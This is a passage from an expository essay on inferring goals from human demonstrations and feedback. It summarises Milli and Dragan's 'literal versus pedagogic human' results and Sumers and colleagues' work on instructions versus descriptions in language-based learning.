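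A learner that assumes all its raters are teaching can go wrong if some are merely reporting. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines this risk in learning from demonstrations. It calls a person literal if she simply does the task well and pedagogic if she chooses her actions to inform the robot. The robot can assume it is learning from either kind of person.

In their example, a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass by watching a person. A literal person uses the grass and the pavement equally often if grass is allowed, and keeps to the pavement if it isn't. If both rules are equally likely at first and the robot sees her on the pavement, a robot that assumes she is literal puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A pedagogic person would always walk on the grass when it was allowed, to show the robot that it is. A robot that expects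 this and sees her on the pavement concludes that grass is certainly forbidden, which is unfounded if she was just walking home.

Milli and Dragan prove that one mismatch is never worse than the other. Write U(person, robot) for how well the pair does. Then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first step holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because the pedagogic person chose her behaviour to do at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. So in any task where the person and robot share a goal, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

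According to the theorem, the pedagogic robot should do better than the literal one when people are teaching, but it did not when Milli and Dragan tested both on human data. They used demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people on small grids with three colours of tile, each colour either safe or penalised. Some people earned points only for their own route, while others also earned points for what a learner would later do after seeing it. The robot had to infer which of eight reward functions was the true one. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, although this difference was not significant.

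One reason is that people trying to teach don't all do it the way the model expects. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal robot in the simulation, so the mixture explains only part of the result. People must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

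A model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately doesn't necessarily infer their goals more accurately. Milli and Dragan gave the robot a blend of the two models that predicted the demonstrations far better, but its inferences did not improve. They also construct an example with nine observations in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, yet gives the true goals a lower probability, 0.125 against 0.148. (Their printed formula for the second figure has an exponent one too high, which would reverse the result.)

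This is a serious objection to building teaching into a learner, but it doesn't support the reward reading. Milli and Dragan's literal robot still treats behaviour as evidence about a goal and never tries to collect the behaviour as reward, so it is more like the action-signalling learner than the dog that paced outside the house. The objection applies most directly to learners that draw strong conclusions from what a teacher would have done otherwise. The closest parallel for feedback is in Loftin and colleagues' simulations, where a learner that assumed the wrong kind of trainer usually failed, while one that inferred nothing from silence was only slow.

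One reply is to let the learner infer how a person is communicating along with what she wants. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues do this for language in *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), using a mushroom-picking game. A speaker can give an instruction, such as which mushroom to pick, or describe a feature, such as how bad blue mushrooms are. Instructions work best if the listener will make only one choice under supervision, but descriptions work better if it will go on choosing alone, because they apply to mushrooms it hasn't seen.

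A listener that wrongly thinks the speaker is planning for the long term will read too much into an instruction meant for one patch. Sumers and colleagues therefore have the listener jointly estimate the speaker's values and her horizon, meaning how many choices she has in mind. They report that this reduces the damage from a wrong assumption and that the listener recovered people's values in an experiment. I-SABL similarly infers a trainer's habits from her silences. Milli and Dragan's blended model shows that adding flexibility is not enough by itself. Whether it helps has to be tested by measuring how well the learner infers the goal.

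The other response is to keep the learner simple and make people's feedback easier to interpret. Milli and Dragan suggest that a simple robot might even learn better if it is easier to teach. A company that collects comparisons can partly do this by telling raters either to report which answer is better or to choose the one that would teach the AI most, and then fitting a model of their choices that matches the instruction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' results suggest that training raters to follow such an instruction would work better than rewording the question, provided the training doesn't exhaust them.
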